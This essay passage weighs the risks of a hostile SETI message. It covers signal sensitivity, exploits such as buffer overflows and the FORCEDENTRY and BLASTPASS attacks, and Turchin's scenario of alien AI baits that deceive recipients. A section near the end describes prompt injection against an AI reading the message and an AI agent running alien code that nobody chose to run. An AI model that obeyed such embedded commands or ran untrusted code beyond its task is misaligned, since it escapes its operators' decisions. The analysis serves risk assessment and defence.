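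Sensitivity is a harder problem than storage. In a news article that robot.lk reposted, Shostak estimated that reading a message might take 10,000 times the antenna area needed to detect a steady signal. A receiver can add up the energy of a steady tone for minutes, but it has to pick out each bit of a message from the noise in the short time that bit lasts. If a tone takes 100 seconds to detect and a message of the same power carries 100 bits a second, each bit arrives with a ten-thousandth of the energy used to detect the tone.

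Repetition can make up the difference if the recipients can line up the copies precisely and add them together. In the best case, 10,000 copies would help as much as 10,000 times the antenna area. At 100 bits a second, sending 10,000 copies of CosmicOS would take just under two years, but sending 10,000 copies of a one-gigabyte message would take 25,000 years. A faint source could therefore get a short program through to patient listeners, but a large AI would need a strong signal or much bigger antennas.

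The sender could also spread a slow message over a wide band, as navigation satellites do. *A Better Way to Search for ETI Signals* explains that GPS satellites spread 50 bits a second over about 5 megahertz, and a receiver that knows the spreading pattern can recover them from a signal a thousand times weaker than the noise. The message would be much harder to recover for a recipient who doesn't know the pattern.

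### When one wrong bit matters

One wrong bit in a program can stop it or change what it does, whereas one in a photograph leaves only a harmless speck. If one bit in a thousand arrives wrong, a one-gigabyte program will contain about 8 million errors.

The simplest remedy is to record several passes of the loop and take a majority vote on each bit. Centauri Dreams' *Is Energy a Key to Interstellar Communication?* (2013) makes the general point that a sender can tolerate errors in each transmission if recipients can combine many of them. With three copies, a bit comes out wrong only if it is wrong in at least two of them, which happens about three times in a million and leaves some 24,000 errors. With seven copies, the expected number is about 0.3. These figures assume that errors occur at random. Receiving seven copies of a gigabyte would take six and a half days on Carrigan's channel and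 nearly 18 years on Turchin's.

McConnell considers majority voting wasteful and recommends error-correcting codes, which add fewer, carefully chosen check bits. But compressed and encoded data looks like random numbers, and a stranger could hardly guess the method. The sender can solve this by sending the opening in plain, repetitive form, using it to teach a programming language, and then providing an "unpack" program for the rest. CosmicOS's *A question of character* (2014) likewise leaves error correction and compression until the recipient has learned the basics.

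### Whether anyone could read the primer

Weird Things' *the trouble with an alien-human dictionary* (2011), a sceptical blog post about CosmicOS, objects that even simple binary messages rest on many assumptions about how aliens think of computers and information. The same doubt applies to messages we receive. People haven't managed to translate whale calls, even though whales are fellow mammals. McConnell takes this seriously but points out that whales aren't trying to be understood by people, whereas whoever wrote a primer would be.

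There have been a few human trials. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a blind test in which Busch wrote a message of about 75 kilobits and Reddick tried to read it. She received roughly three copies' worth of the content, with 10 to 20 per cent missing from the start and about 2 per cent of the rest gone. Working mostly with pencil and paper, she noticed that two strings were far more common than the others and occurred equally often, and deduced that they were brackets. She then worked out equality, numbers and arithmetic. The move from mathematics to physics was the hardest part, but after about 12 hours she had correctly identified a description of the Sun, its planets and the Earth's atmosphere. Five undergraduates also tried the message for up to an hour each, and three found the brackets.

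The message mistakenly gives the mathematical constant *e* as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. Reddick still recognized the constant, perhaps because another line gives its square correctly. A human reader can correct such a mistake, but a computer would calculate with the wrong number.

A much larger group got as far as running a program from a fictional alien transmission. The organisers of an annual programming contest released the transmission in instalments in 2020, and contestants decoded it together. *Message From Space* (Ivan Zaitsev, 2020) records their progress from numbers and equality through functions and lists to instructions for drawing. *ICFPC 2020* (2020), a contestant's account, describes how one "huge message" turned out to be a program for a "galaxy simulator", written in a language that the earlier messages had taught.

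Humans wrote all these puzzles, as they did the Arecibo message, and the contest used operations that many contestants would have known. The trials still show that a fairly short primer can take a stranger from nothing to a working program if the two sides share enough mathematics. An alien author might do mathematics so differently that nobody on Earth could understand even the start of the primer.

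Running a program also takes much less understanding than working out what it is for. One reader of McConnell's essay, a programmer for more than 13 years, doubted that anyone could cope with alien software, having often struggled with colleagues' recent code. Another replied that people regularly work out what malicious software does without its source code, even when its authors have tried to prevent this. But recipients could start the program without understanding its code. They would need to know only what perhaps a dozen operations mean.

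## Whether merely reading the data could infect a computer

Carrigan's *The Ultimate Hacker* discusses messages that attack the computer reading them. Carrigan called the imagined sender a "SETI hacker". *Little green hackers* (2005), a sceptical blog post, quotes a passage from his second paper in which a virus in the message takes over the receiving computer. Carrigan warned that the damage might be done before anyone noticed the attack or had time to turn off the power.

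Carrigan was especially worried about sharing the data. *SETI@home* describes how the project sent its recordings over the internet to more than 100,000 home computers. Sample (2005), in *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, reported Carrigan's fear that an unchecked signal could cause widespread damage to computers, whether or not its senders intended it. The averaging that Shostak compared to a microbe filter would not have helped, because the project sent the recorded wave itself to the home computers for analysis.

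The security expert Bruce Schneier made fun of the idea in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* (2005), but it has continued to appear in scholarly literature. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), a survey of contact scenarios, includes a message that damages human technology much as a computer virus does.

### The objection that nobody could write such a virus

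Computer scientists gave Carrigan the standard reply that a distant sender couldn't know how our computers and software work. The astronomer Milan Ćirković takes the risk more seriously than most, but made a similar point in io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* He said that a virus becomes less efficient the more kinds of computer it has to work on, and that an alien virus would have to be "general to a fantastic degree".

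Turchin reports in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* that programmers also reply that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory. *Little green hackers* adds that a virus does nothing until somebody runs it, which people would have to do knowingly.

According to Turchin, Carrigan answered that one can work out what an unfamiliar program does from its code. That is true, but it requires having the code, and a distant sender wouldn't have ours.

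The point about the sender's ignorance is strong, but the other two replies are weaker because data can take control of a computer without anyone choosing to run it.

### How data takes control

A program reads data into a reserved stretch of memory called a buffer. Suppose a programmer reserves 1,024 bytes for each record, and the program copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. If a record is 1,100 bytes long, the last 76 bytes go into the memory just past the buffer and replace whatever was there. This is called a buffer overflow, and when it happens by accident, it usually causes wrong results or a crash.

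An attacker can also use a buffer overflow to run code. When a program breaks off to do a subtask, such as reading a record, it stores a return address, the place in memory where it should resume afterwards. This address is often stored close to the buffer. An attacker can make the record just long enough that its last few bytes replace the return address with the address of the buffer. When the subtask ends, the processor goes to the buffer and carries out the attacker's bytes as instructions.

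This attack doesn't require anyone to run code knowingly. But the attacker has to know how far the return address is from the buffer, where the buffer is in memory, and which bytes encode useful instructions for the processor.

### Leech's odds

Marcus Leech estimated how likely a distant sender would be to guess all of this. According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), he had been security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet.

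Leech assumes conditions very favorable to the sender. The aliens have worked out from our broadcasts that we use binary, eight-bit bytes and addresses of about 32 bits. The astronomers recover and record every bit of the message, and their software has full control of the computer.

Leech supposes that astronomers' software might arrange the relevant memory in any of 10⁸ ways, and that the part of the message that must match the arrangement is between 256 and 4,096 bytes long. At 10 kilobytes a second, trying every arrangement would take between one and 16 months. But the buffer also has about 10⁹ possible addresses, so the chance of getting both right in one attempt is 1 in 10¹⁷. Sending every combination would take about 80 million years with the shortest attempts and 1.3 billion years with the longest.

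Even if the sender makes the processor jump to the right place, the bytes there must also form a working program. Leech allows 400 bytes for wrecking the computer and 400 for spreading to others, and supposes that a billion different 800-byte sequences would work. Leech puts the total number of possible 800-byte sequences at 10²⁰⁰⁰, but each byte has 256 possible values, so the total is 256⁸⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹²⁷.

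| What the sender has to get right | Leech's odds | Corrected odds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory layout | 1 in 10⁸ | 1 in 10⁸ |
| Address of the buffer | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10⁹ |
| A working 800-byte program | 1 in 10¹⁹⁹¹ | 1 in 10¹⁹¹⁸ |
| All of them in the same attempt | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁹³⁵ |

Leech's odds are too long by a factor of 10⁷³, but correcting them makes no practical difference. The figures of 10⁸ layouts and a billion working programs are also guesses, but the attack would still be implausible if either were wrong by a factor of a million.

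The conclusion depends on the sender getting no feedback. Leech points out that the sender can't build up the attack in stages, and calls it "all or nothing". A sender who could tell when the layout was right would keep it and move on to the address, so the numbers of attempts would be added instead of multiplied. Trying 10⁸ layouts and then 10⁹ addresses would take about 11 months of sending instead of 80 million years. If the sender could also confirm the program one byte at a time, 800 bytes would need at most 800 × 256 attempts, or about 200,000. Human attackers can sometimes work this way on a program whose code they don't have, by sending it inputs and watching how it responds. A sender 40 light-years away would wait 80 years for each response.

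The calculation understates the sender's chances because it assumes random bytes. An engineer who had to guess the language of a foreign processor would think of plausible designs and write programs for those. Transmission time would still limit the number of guesses. An attempt containing an 800-byte program takes about a tenth of a second to send, so ten years of continuous transmission would allow some 3 billion attempts. That is enough to try every combination of answers to 31 yes-or-no questions. Leech's layouts and addresses alone amount to 56 such questions, and the manuals for a modern processor run to thousands of pages.

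Leech is also generous to the sender in assuming that the message's own bits end up in the computer's memory. A radio search stores measurements of a wave mixed with noise, at a rate and in a format that the sender doesn't know. The sender therefore couldn't be confident of placing even one chosen byte in memory.

This is what security experts call "security through obscurity", protection that lasts only while the attacker doesn't know how the system works. Leech admits that they usually have a low opinion of it.

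### What attackers can do when they know the target

Attackers on Earth take over phones by sending them an image. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, analysed one such attack, called FORCEDENTRY. NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments, developed it, and it was used against a Saudi activist. The attack worked without the victim opening or clicking on anything.

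The attack arrived as a file whose name ended in ".gif". The iPhone's software chose a decoder based on the file's contents rather than its name, so the sender could target any of more than 20 image decoders. The file was actually in an old format for compressing black-and-white scans, which reconstructs a page by combining groups of pixels with logical operations such as "and" and "or". A flaw in the decoder let the attackers extend the drawing area over other parts of the phone's memory, so operations meant for pixels changed the data stored there.

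The attackers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer out of these logical operations, much as CosmicOS builds circuits out of "unless" gates. The attackers' computer had a circuit for adding 64-bit numbers, and it ran the next stage of the attack.

This is a good answer to the programmers who told Carrigan that computers keep data and programs apart. The small computer worked even though the phone's processor never treated the drawing commands as its own instructions. The decoder carried them out one after another, as it would for any scan, and together they performed a computation. Without the flaw, though, the commands could have changed only the picture.

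The attackers also knew exactly which decoder they were dealing with. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) illustrates how much this matters, using a 2023 attack on iPhones that relied on a different image format. The malicious image was 5.5 megabytes, but only about a kilobyte of it triggered the flaw. Most of the rest arranged the phone's memory so that the damage would fall in the right place. Beer had the original files but couldn't get the attack to work on a test phone. It seemed to work only on a small range of operating system versions, and Beer had no phone that matched exactly. If slightly different software can make an attack fail, a sender who has never seen a phone has little hope of making one work.

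A more recent case follows the same pattern. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered Android spyware that it named LANDFALL. Attackers hid it in image files, apparently sent over WhatsApp, and a flaw in Samsung's image software let it run, possibly without any action by the victim. The spyware could record through the microphone, track the phone's location, and collect photos and contacts. Its code listed specific Samsung Galaxy models, including the S22, S23 and S24. The attackers were using it by mid-2024, and Samsung fixed the flaw in April 2025.

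### An exploit made of DNA

Astronomers' software, unlike phone software, doesn't have to withstand attacks every day. The closest comparison may be with genetics, where instruments also turn something physical into data. *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing* (Ney, Koscher and colleagues, 2017) examined whether a strand of DNA could be used to attack the computer that reads it.

DNA has four kinds of building block, so each block can stand for two bits. The researchers wrote an exploit and translated it into a DNA sequence. They had to revise their first version because it contained too few of two of the blocks for a company to manufacture. They then put the strand through a sequencing machine, which produced an ordinary data file. When a program compressed that file, the exploit gave the researchers remote control of the computer.

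The researchers made their attack easier by adding a flaw to a copy of a real compression tool and switching off the computer's standard protections against buffer overflows. Their summary for the public, the University of Washington's *Computer Security and Privacy in DNA Sequencing*, stresses that they knew of no real attacks of this kind and saw no cause for alarm.

The experiment still shows that an exploit can work after passing through a physical medium and a measuring instrument. The team's survey of real software, which examined 13 widely used DNA programs, may be more relevant to SETI. The team readily found three buffer overflows that nobody had planted. Such flaws can last for years in a field where nobody has tried to attack the software.

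Astronomy software may have similar weaknesses. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student working on SETI at Berkeley, told io9 that the group's search software never executes or decodes its input, but also doesn't check it as rigorously as a security-conscious programmer would. Siemion made an exception for SETI@home, which security professionals had vetted. Siemion thought aliens might be able to cause an overflow if they knew the software and computers very deeply, as the attackers did in all of these cases.

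### How a sender could know more

Aliens could learn something about us from our radio and television broadcasts, but that information would be badly out of date. If they are 40 light-years away, a message that arrives in 2026 left them in 1986, when they were receiving broadcasts from 1946, two years before a computer first ran a program from its own electronic memory. Leech notes that popular culture included little about how computers work until the 1980s, so senders would have to be within about 23 light-years to have learned from it. Even those broadcasts would mostly have shown what a computer looked like on a desk, and hardly ever how its memory was arranged.

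*Keeping watch for interstellar viruses* reported in 2003 that Carrigan had pointed out that Earth's early broadcasts had already passed some 400 stars, all within 50 light-years. But only stars within 25 light-years had had time to answer. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, which leaves about 50 stars.

An alien probe in the solar system, which Hippke and Learned mention as a possible source of a message, could pick up our current transmissions within hours. If it could also exchange data with our computers, it would have the feedback that Leech's sender lacks. However, it would then have no particular reason to attack astronomers. Siemion suggested that the thousands of satellite ground stations, or the billions of mobile phones that are always listening for a signal, would make much better targets.

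A distant sender could also get around the problem by having us build the software that the message attacks. People might decode a primer and then write software to the message's specification, perhaps to decompress its pictures. The sender would know how that software should behave, having designed the format. The sender could even design the specification to make programming mistakes more likely, for example by making it hard to tell in advance how much memory a picture will need.

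The sender still wouldn't know what processor the programmers used, or where in memory their buffers were, so an exploit aimed at a mistake in their code would face most of Leech's odds against success. But a program written for a computer that the message itself describes would run perfectly once people had emulated that computer. It might also be able to work by trial and error, making millions of attempts a second. Leech's argument applies only to data that arrives from far away and has to succeed without feedback from the computer it targets.

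### When an AI reads the message first

Astronomers may well give a mysterious signal to an AI system before any person looks at it, which was hardly a possibility when Leech did the calculation. A large language model receives the user's request and the material to be processed as one long sequence, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read. In attacks that security researchers call prompt injection, people have hidden commands in web pages and emails, and models asked only to summarise the text have sometimes carried them out. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about processors or memory, because the commands can be in ordinary language.

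An alien sender wouldn't know any human language, but a model that had learned the message's language from its primer could in principle read a command in it. It is much less clear that the model would obey. Models can follow requests in a cipher that a user has just taught them, which suggests that they might, but such a cipher only encodes a human language. Researchers have also found strings of apparent gibberish that make models misbehave, but usually by running many trials on the same model or a similar one, which a distant sender can't do.

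A more ordinary problem is that AI systems now routinely write and run programs. If astronomers asked one to decode a message, it might write an emulator and start the alien program because that was the obvious next step, even if the message contained no hidden command to do so. No person would have decided to run the program, and perhaps nobody would notice until later. The astronomers could avoid this by giving the system that reads the message no means of running code or contacting other computers, but this would make it a less capable decoder.

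### Accepting only simple formats

The standard defence against malicious input is to accept as little as possible. The recipients choose a format so simple that they can write down exactly which inputs are valid. Before any other program processes the input, their software compares all of it with that description and rejects anything that doesn't fit.

The Arecibo message would be easy to handle in this way. A valid input is exactly 1,679 bits, so the program reserves memory for that many and processes each one identically. The data doesn't affect how much memory the program reserves or what it does next, so a hostile sender would have very few ways to exploit it.

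A decoder has to check data before using it. The one that BLASTPASS attacked checked whether certain tables in the image were valid only after it had built them, in a memory space large enough only for valid tables. By the time it detected an invalid table and stopped, it had already written past the end of that space.

The software also has to enforce the rule strictly. After FORCEDENTRY, Apple cut the number of image formats that the vulnerable part of its messaging software would accept. Two years later, BLASTPASS still got in through a type of file that was apparently supposed to contain only PNG images. The attackers renamed images in other formats to end in ".png", and the phone decoded them.

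The University of Washington team recommends checking the length of everything that goes into a buffer and using memory-safe programming languages, which stop a program from writing past a buffer's end. Either measure would block the overflow in Leech's calculation, no matter how much the sender knew.

Raw telescope data suits a strict format well. The receiver takes a fixed number of measurements each second, and each is a number within a fixed range, so nothing in the sky can make a recording longer than the software is designed to handle. The software's list of possible signals in a recording needs more care because its length depends on the sky. For example, a program with room for 100 entries must be able to handle a 101st safely.

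Reading the data safely gets harder as the message becomes more interesting. A strict format can hold numbers, plain pictures and the opening of a primer, but it can't hold compressed material that comes with its own decompression program, because the recipients would have to accept the program too. They could limit the program's memory and running time and check that it produced only a plain picture, but they would still be deliberately running alien code.

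## How recipients could be persuaded to build or run it

The sender of a Trojan-horse message designs both the computer and the program, so the program doesn't have to fit a computer the sender has never seen, as an exploit does. People on Earth put the two together by writing the emulator and finding their own mistakes, and they pay for the electricity. In *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, a working draft of the 2018 article, Turchin calls direct infection of our computers implausible but thinks a sender could get human help. Criminals often rely on their victims' help too, because emailing somebody an attachment with an interesting name is usually easier than finding a flaw in the software that opens it.

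### A warning from 1971

In 1971 NASA and Stanford University carried out a design study, Project Cyclops, for a system of radio telescopes that could detect other civilizations. The Cyclops team considered four hazards of contact: invasion, exploitation, subversion and culture shock. They thought invasion unlikely because travel between stars is so expensive, but subversion more plausible. Aliens who pretended to teach or help us might lead us to build devices that gave them control over us. The team's example was a computer-controlled biochemistry experiment that created the aliens' own form of life on Earth, which is close to the plot of *A for Andromeda*. The only defences they suggested were security measures and a healthy amount of suspicion.

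Yet on the next page they concluded that detecting a signal doesn't endanger us, and that any risk begins when we reply. The two statements are inconsistent, since people could build a device from received plans without replying. The team had introduced all four hazards as risks of revealing our existence, and may not have noticed that this one exists even if we stay silent.

The Congressional Research Service's *Possibility of Intelligent Life Elsewhere in the Universe* (1977), written for a House committee, repeats mainly the reassuring part. It quotes the conclusion about replying and describes us as fairly safe because nobody would have to respond. It also mentions that malevolent senders could transmit messages that seem kind, and it advises caution, at least at first, about accepting the senders' advice.

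### Turchin's scenario, stage by stage

Turchin's scenario is much more detailed, with 15 stages in one version. Condensed to eight, they look like this:

| Stage | Support that Turchin gives | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile civilization sets up a beacon | A list of possible motives | Assumed |
| Astronomers notice it and find the data transmitter | They have checked a strange star for radio signals before | Argued |
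| People understand the pictures | Eyes evolved many times, and both sides know radio | Argued, but success assumed |
| People emulate the computer | Simple universal computers exist | Argued |
| A bait persuades some of them to run the program | Four kinds of bait | Partly argued |
| Somebody runs it | Many people have copies, and they distrust each other | Argued |
| The program gets access to the outside world | People underestimate AI | Mostly assumed |
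| It controls enough machinery to do without people | An imagined example | Assumed |

The star KIC 8462852 is the precedent for the second stage. When astronomers saw it dim in a strange, irregular way, some suggested that alien structures were passing in front of it, and others checked it for radio signals. A real beacon would surely get at least as much attention.

The case for the pictures is weaker. Turchin argues that there is "no doubt" people will recognise the images, because both they and the sender will badly want the message to be understood. But scholars badly wanted to read Egyptian hieroglyphs for centuries, and made little progress until they had the Rosetta Stone, which repeats its text in Greek.

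The bait has a similar problem. A sender can teach arithmetic by example, but to say "we will cure your diseases" it needs some way to express disease, curing and a promise. In Turchin's draft, the sender explains the bait in images, which might be enough for a simple offer. Pictures could show a sick creature, then the computer, then the same creature in good health. An offer of power over the other recipients seems harder to convey in pictures. Reddick needed about 12 hours to get from brackets to a description of the solar system, and that message was meant to convey facts, not intentions.

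For the last two stages, Turchin relies on Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argue that a sufficiently capable AI could deceive people as easily as an adult deceives a child. In Turchin's example, the program offers its owner immortality and asks for data on human biology, then for an experiment in a rented laboratory, which gives it microbes that it can control. (Whether people could keep a running program isolated is a problem of its own.)

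Turchin warns that finding a mistake in the scenario wouldn't prove SETI safe, because an attacker needs only one hole in a system's security, while a defender has to close them all. That is true of security in general, but this scenario is a threat only if all eight of its stages hold. The draft puts the risk of extinction from such a message at 1 per cent. Nobody can measure how likely the assumed stages are, so the figure mostly reflects how seriously Turchin takes the idea.

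### Four kinds of bait

Turchin describes four cons that a sender might try:

- **Aid.** The senders admit that the program is an AI but lie about its goals. They call it a gift that will solve our medical and energy problems.
- **Power.** They promise whoever runs the program power over the other recipients, which starts a race to run it first.
- **A threat.** They warn of a danger, such as an enemy civilization, and invite us to join a "Galactic Alliance" for protection. Joining requires building an installation from their plans.
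- **A network.** They offer access to a galactic internet with vast databases, for which we need a more powerful receiver that includes computers.

An earlier version of the scenario, which Turchin posted in 2013, has a different fourth bait. The senders explain that sending messages takes fewer resources than any other way of exploring the universe, and ask us to run an AI that will study our world and report back. This may be more convincing than a gift, since it gives the senders an ordinary reason for sending the message. Turchin also suggests that a message could look like private correspondence between two other civilizations. People who believed they were eavesdropping would be less likely to suspect that someone had written it for them.

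The baits would tempt different people. Someone dying of an incurable disease might accept an offer of aid that a healthy person would refuse. A warning of an approaching enemy works against caution in general, because anyone who wants to spend ten years studying the program seems to be wasting the time available for defence. The network offer requires a bigger receiver, which many astronomers want anyway. An offer of power is unusual because even if nearly everybody rejects it, they still have reason to fear that someone else will accept.

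Turchin admits that any of these claims could be true. A generous civilization might well offer medical help and send it as a program, so recipients who rejected every such offer would sometimes reject a real one.

### When thousands of people have a copy

In the 2013 version, Turchin argues that the number of recipients is more dangerous than the bait. If tens of thousands of people had the message, someone would run the program out of curiosity even if it came with no promises.

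The arithmetic supports this, up to a point. Suppose that *n* groups have the program and each has a probability *p* of running it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them runs it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each group has a 0.01 per cent chance of building or running the program, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent with 100 groups, 10 per cent with 1,000 and 63 per cent with 10,000. To bring the chance back down to 1 per cent with 10,000 groups, each group's probability would have to be about one in a million.

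Only one group has to decode the message. If somebody published a working emulator, anyone with a laptop could run the program, so *n* could be large even if few groups could manage the decoding.

Independence is a big assumption, however. People who had the message would read the same warnings and live under similar laws, so their decisions would tend to be correlated. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the bait is very persuasive, in which case each group has a 1 per cent chance of running the program, and that otherwise no group runs it. Each group's overall probability is still 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 10,000 runs it falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

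Differences between the groups have the opposite effect. If 9,999 of them would never run the program and one fanatic certainly would, the average probability is again 0.01 per cent, but the chance that somebody runs it is 100 per cent. Turchin's 2013 version mentions people obsessed with death who might volunteer to help an invasion. Nobody knows *p*, and knowing the average wouldn't be enough to estimate the risk, because the risk depends so much on the least cautious people.

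### Well-meaning people who guess wrong

The least cautious group might have excellent intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an action that any one of several people can take and that will affect everybody. They all want what is best for everyone, and each relies on their own judgement. If the action is harmful, the decision falls to whoever overestimates its value the most. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the number of people grows, because the largest overestimate is likely to be larger.

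In the model, the action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people estimates it as *V* plus a random error. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five.

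The model also assumes that people are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but a bait is meant to make them too optimistic. If it raised everybody's estimate by half a unit, each person's chance of a mistake would rise to 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of four people would act would rise to 77 per cent.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position would be less willing to act alone. Someone who wanted to run the program would have to ask why nobody else with a copy had done so, and count that as evidence against running it. They could also require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Alternatively, the group could hold a majority vote and stick to the result.

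Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they met the following February. But the microbiologists had laboratories and reputations to lose, and an anonymous person with a downloaded file might have neither. Consultation could also make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues note that sometimes the disputed act is sharing the information, and a group that sent the message to others for comment would increase *N*.

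*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people who defied the consensus have often done much good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. But Semmelweis could try handwashing in one hospital clinic and count the deaths, and anyone who thought it a mistake could stop. Someone who started a seed AI might not be able to limit the experiment in that way. The essay does allow for particular caution about sharing weapons technology.

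### Rivalry between states

Governments might compete for the message too. In *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence: A Realpolitik Consideration*, Wisian and Traphagan (2020) see a risk of conflict if states believe they can monopolise contact with another civilization. In an article for Centauri Dreams, Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, supposes that only about a dozen installations could communicate over interstellar distances. American and allied forces decided to destroy far more sites than that in Iraq, so a superpower might think it could protect its own access and cut off everyone else's. This could start a war even if the aliens were not hostile and had sent nothing useful.

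Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that such a monopoly is implausible. Large radio telescopes are expensive because they can observe most of the sky at many frequencies. Once people know a signal's position and frequency, they need only a narrow-band receiver and a dish that can follow one point in the sky. Many ordinary satellite dishes could do this, alone or combined, for between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. Rivals would also have time to build their own equipment during a conversation, because even the nearest star is four light-years away and an answer would take at least eight years.

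Wright and colleagues consider secrecy the greater danger. Wisian and Traphagan recommend tighter security at observatories, but new guards and restrictions could convince other governments that astronomers had found something, and provoke the espionage and conflict the measures were supposed to prevent. Wright and colleagues would rather scientists publish their data and explain to officials why a monopoly wouldn't work.

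The two sides answered each other in *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?* (Cooper, 2022). Wisian said that the scenario was possible rather than likely, and that what governments believed about a signal would matter more than the facts. Wright said of a shared detection that "you can’t guard the coordinates and frequency with guns". The press reported both the coordinates and the frequency of Breakthrough Listen's candidate signal from Proxima Centauri while the project was still checking it. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who helped draft the first SETI protocol, was less sure that people would share a discovery, because an intelligence agency might detect a signal first and keep quiet to avoid revealing what its equipment could do.

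Wright and colleagues seem right about a strong beacon, but their argument is weaker for a Trojan-horse message. Such a message needs no conversation, so the eight-year delay gives rivals no time to catch up. Wright told Cooper that a one-way encyclopedia would be an exception. Small dishes may also be unable to read a faint message. If Shostak is right that reading a message can take 10,000 times the antenna area needed to detect a steady tone, the country with the largest telescope could have a long head start.

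Wright and colleagues also argue that alien science would be useless to people who weren't close to discovering it themselves, much as medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons. A program is different because people can run it without understanding it. Wright and colleagues mention advanced AI as a field where alien information might give a lasting advantage.

Their remedy was meant for a different scenario, and it has a drawback in Turchin's. Publishing the data would remove a motive for conflict, but it would also make *n* as large as possible. If only one government had a copy, *n* would be 1, but that government would have a reason to hurry before the secret got out. It would also struggle to reassure other countries. Turchin expects them to treat a promise not to run the code, or an appeal to them not to run it, as a sign that the speaker has already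 gained something from it.

### Minds that the sender has never met

A distant sender has to write the whole con in advance, for minds that may not exist yet. Human con artists usually share a language with their victims, know a lot about them, and can change the story when a victim looks doubtful. The sender can't assume that recipients fear death or have rivals, so a promise of long life or of power over rivals may not tempt them. Wright and colleagues write that we don't know what an alien mind would find "obvious or clear". They report a consensus that even other humans would find the Arecibo message too obscure, although it was supposed to be easy to understand.

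Turchin replies that anyone who receives the message must have radio, electronics and computers, which rules out the strangest minds. He adds that the con doesn't have to work on every recipient. A swindler may be satisfied with one victim in a hundred, and a sender who reaches thousands of civilizations could be too. This explains why a sender might try, but it gives less support to the claim that Earth is in danger, because we might be among the recipients who aren't fooled.

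Another reply is that one creature can manipulate another without understanding it. Turchin tells of a student in Moscow who studied bees in a botanical garden and kept having trouble with a guard, who usually wore a green jersey. The student trained the bees to attack a green board, and the next time the guard came by in the jersey, they attacked. But the student could experiment on the bees and see what worked, whereas a sender thousands of light-years away has no such access to us.

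Turchin suggests that an old civilization could know the common types of recipient, especially if it had already deceived many of them, and could write its message for a typical recipient. It might also have simulated how different kinds of minds would respond. Learning from earlier victims requires that such messages have worked before, which they might have if victims send out further copies. Simulation doesn't require that, but the sender would still have to guess which minds to simulate.

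The sender could also include many baits. At 100 bits a second, a bait of 100,000 bits takes about 17 minutes to send, so a year-long message has room for thousands. A long list of unrelated offers would look suspicious, but a recipient might understand only a few of them.

The objection is weakest when the motive is curiosity. A species that builds telescopes to search for messages from other civilizations presumably wants to know what they contain, and some of its members might run an unexplained program just to find out what it does.

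## Messages that make their victims send more copies

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* describes an interstellar message that would use each victim to reach new ones. In Turchin's summary, people download an artificial intelligence from space because it promises its owner new opportunities. The program deceives its hosts, makes millions of copies of itself and destroys the hosts. It then uses the planet's resources to transmit "child" copies toward other planets. Turchin compares this to a virus, or to a digger wasp, which lays its eggs on other insects so that the larvae can eat them.

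Turchin's scenario also ends with the program retransmitting the message once it no longer needs people, probably after turning the solar system's matter into a transmitter like the one that sent the original.

A cycle like this would explain why anyone keeps sending such messages. Each copy causes the next to be sent, so no civilization has to want to harm strangers for millions of years. Turchin suggests that the process could even start by accident, if a harmless research program meant to study its hosts and report home changed in a way that made it spread like a cancer.

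Moravec also imagined a version with no program in it. The message contains an order to rebroadcast it in at least ten thousand directions with ten million watts of power, "Or else," with no explanation of the threat. Ten million watts is roughly what a small town uses, so people who only half believed the threat might decide it was easier to obey than to risk ignoring it.

*Interstellar Viruses*, an Edge essay by the historian of technology George Dyson, treats self-copying messages as a form of life. Organisms that exist as data could travel at the speed of light, and sending them would take few enough resources to be worthwhile even if very few ever found a computer to run on. Dyson once explained this to the physicist Edward Teller, who advised him to write a science fiction book about it instead.

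### What keeps a chain going

Turchin argues that such an attack has to start only once, and then spreads through the universe as an unstoppable wave. Whether it keeps spreading depends on how many new senders each sender creates on average. If that number is below one, the chain dies out, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. For Moravec's chain letter to keep spreading, at least one direction in every ten thousand would have to lead to somebody who obeys.

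A chain of messages can die out even if each sender creates more than one new sender on average. If the average is two and the actual number varies at random, a chain that starts with one sender has about a 20 per cent chance of dying out. If the average is 1.1, the chance is about 82 per cent. A chain that survives its first few generations is much less likely to die out, because many branches would then have to fail.

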